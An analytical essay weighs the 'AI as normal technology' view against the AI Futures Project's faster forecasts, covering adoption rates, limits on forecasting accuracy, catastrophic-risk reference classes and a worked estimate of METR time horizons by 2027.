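A well-known dispute about the future of AI is partly about which reference class AI belongs to. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, group AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal however much they changed the world. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates inventing a method, building products from it, early adoption, and the slow adaptation of organisations and laws. He expects the effects to unfold over decades. His main analogy is the electrification of factories, which took about forty years because owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

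Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make such comparisons useless.

Separating forecasts of AI's capabilities from forecasts of its effects removes some of the disagreement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 reply to their critics, predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, because most obstacles lie in habits, laws and institutions rather than in the AI system. The rapid progress on METR's tasks in 2026 therefore doesn't refute their view, nor would a plateau have vindicated it. The forecast in *AI 2027*, by contrast, depends on capabilities. Electrification is a reasonable analogy for forecasting when hospitals will reorganise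 around AI, but a poor one for forecasting when AI will be able to do a doctor's paperwork.

Each side drew its evidence about adoption from a group likely to support its view. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistics. Courts and insurers are among the most cautious buyers. The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users will set the pace and cited a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A reader pointed out that the survey covered only doctors who already used language models, so it cannot show how common such use is among doctors in general. The stronger part of the reply concerns AI companies themselves, which can adopt a new model the day they finish it. If AI affects progress mostly through those companies,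 the forty years that factories needed are not a relevant comparison.

The two sides also disagree about a ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They think such teams are already close to the "irreducible error", the part that comes from chance. This bound has a solid basis. If an event has a real chance *p*, given everything anyone could know at the time, a forecaster who says *q* will on average score

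$$2(q - p)^2 + 2p(1 - p)$$

Skill can reduce only the first term. When *p* is 80%, a forecaster who correctly says 80% averages 0.32, and one who says 70% averages 0.34, so a ten-point error near the floor is hard to see in the scores. The floor also depends on the information available. If a new kind of poll split events that all looked 80% likely into two equal groups, with chances of 95% and 65%, the best possible average would drop from 0.32 to 0.275.

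So a floor exists, but the formula doesn't show how close people are to it. The AI Futures Project says that putting the limit at the level of today's best forecasters is like seeing someone run at 25 miles per hour and deciding that this must be the speed of light. It argues that the same reasoning would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits in 1980 and individual superforecasters in 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misreads them. They don't think biology sets the limit, and they expect people to improve as their tools and data improve. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward enormous amounts of calculation. That is a real reason to expect a ceiling near the best teams, though they give no number for it.

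Results from 2026 are consistent with their prediction so far. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In December, Ben Wilson analysed a separate set of questions from May to August and found that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025 and was already close to zero in spring 2026. If there were a ceiling, bots would catch up quickly and then stay level, as they have, but two rounds of results are too few to tell a ceiling from a pause. The prediction will also become harder to test as human forecasters start using AI.

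In another exchange, Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because each round of improvement needed careful testing on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, an existence proof that no law of nature makes learning to drive slow. That is correct, but the teenagers already have sixteen years of experience of how objects and people move. The example shows that a well-prepared learner needs little practice, but developers still have to give a car's software that preparation.

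On catastrophic risk, Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful reference class, so probabilities are only personal judgements. They contrast this with nuclear war, where they think a probability such as 10% per decade reflects genuine randomness. The AI Futures Project doubts that the contrast is so sharp. One nuclear conflict in eighty years implies about a 27% chance of another by 2050, and the middle half of estimates on Metaculus ran from 16% to 40%. No sensible forecaster would keep the 27% figure if a president announced an attack on live television. The lack of a good reference class makes a forecast less certain, but it doesn't mean the risk is small. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeals to people mainly because they want it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

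### A question about 2027

To see how much the checks leave to judgement, suppose a forecaster in December 2026 is asked whether METR will report, by 31 December 2027, an AI model with a time horizon of at least 167 hours (about a working month) at 50% reliability. The best models now have time horizons of about 40 hours.

The question is when models will reach a month-long horizon. People routinely finish month-long software projects, which shows that such work is possible but doesn't help predict the date. No physical law forbids a month-long horizon, and models have already passed the ceiling that Ge and colleagues fitted. The most serious alleged bound is Dettmers's practical one, because the last of his "one, maybe two" years of scaling ends in the same month as the question's deadline.

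Headroom is undefined here because a time horizon has no maximum. The forecaster can instead count the doublings still needed, which is log<sub>2</sub>(167/40), or about 2.1. As for inputs, large data centres take years to plan and connect, so most of those that will be running in 2027 are already built or under construction. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to prevent two more doublings. A collapse in investment might prevent them, and the forecaster has to guess how likely that is.

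The trend itself offers several classes, depending on which period counts:

| Period used | Doubling time | Horizon after 13 more months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's latest estimate | 3.6 months | 490 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 129 days | 330 hours |
| METR's original trend | 7 months | 145 hours |

Only the slowest pace misses the target, and it misses narrowly. Another reference class is trends of any kind that have lasted about three years, as the faster pace has. At 3.6 months per doubling, that pace must continue for about seven and a half more months to reach the target, and Gott's rule gives this an 83% chance. A much less favourable class is prominent predictions about AI, of which one in five had come true by August. Most of these predictions required progress to speed up, whereas this question can resolve as yes even if progress slows, so the class deserves little weight. The forecaster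 should still report it because they chose it before seeing what result it would give.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 85% if the recent pace is the right guide and 45% if the original pace is, and trusts the recent pace three times as much. The combined estimate is 75%.

However, METR may not publish a usable number, because it already relies mostly on estimated human times, and measuring a month-long horizon requires even longer tasks. If the forecaster puts the chance of no usable number at 30%, the estimate falls to 53%. At 10% it would be 68%, and at 50% it would be 38%. This probability affects the estimate about as much as the choice of trend does, and none of the historical cases helps the forecaster set it.

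The question's wording also matters. If METR's estimates are all too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, METR could report 167 hours when the true horizon is only 73, and the answer would be yes even though no model could do a month's work. The question also needs a rule, set in advance, for cases where METR publishes only a lower bound, such as "more than 100 hours".
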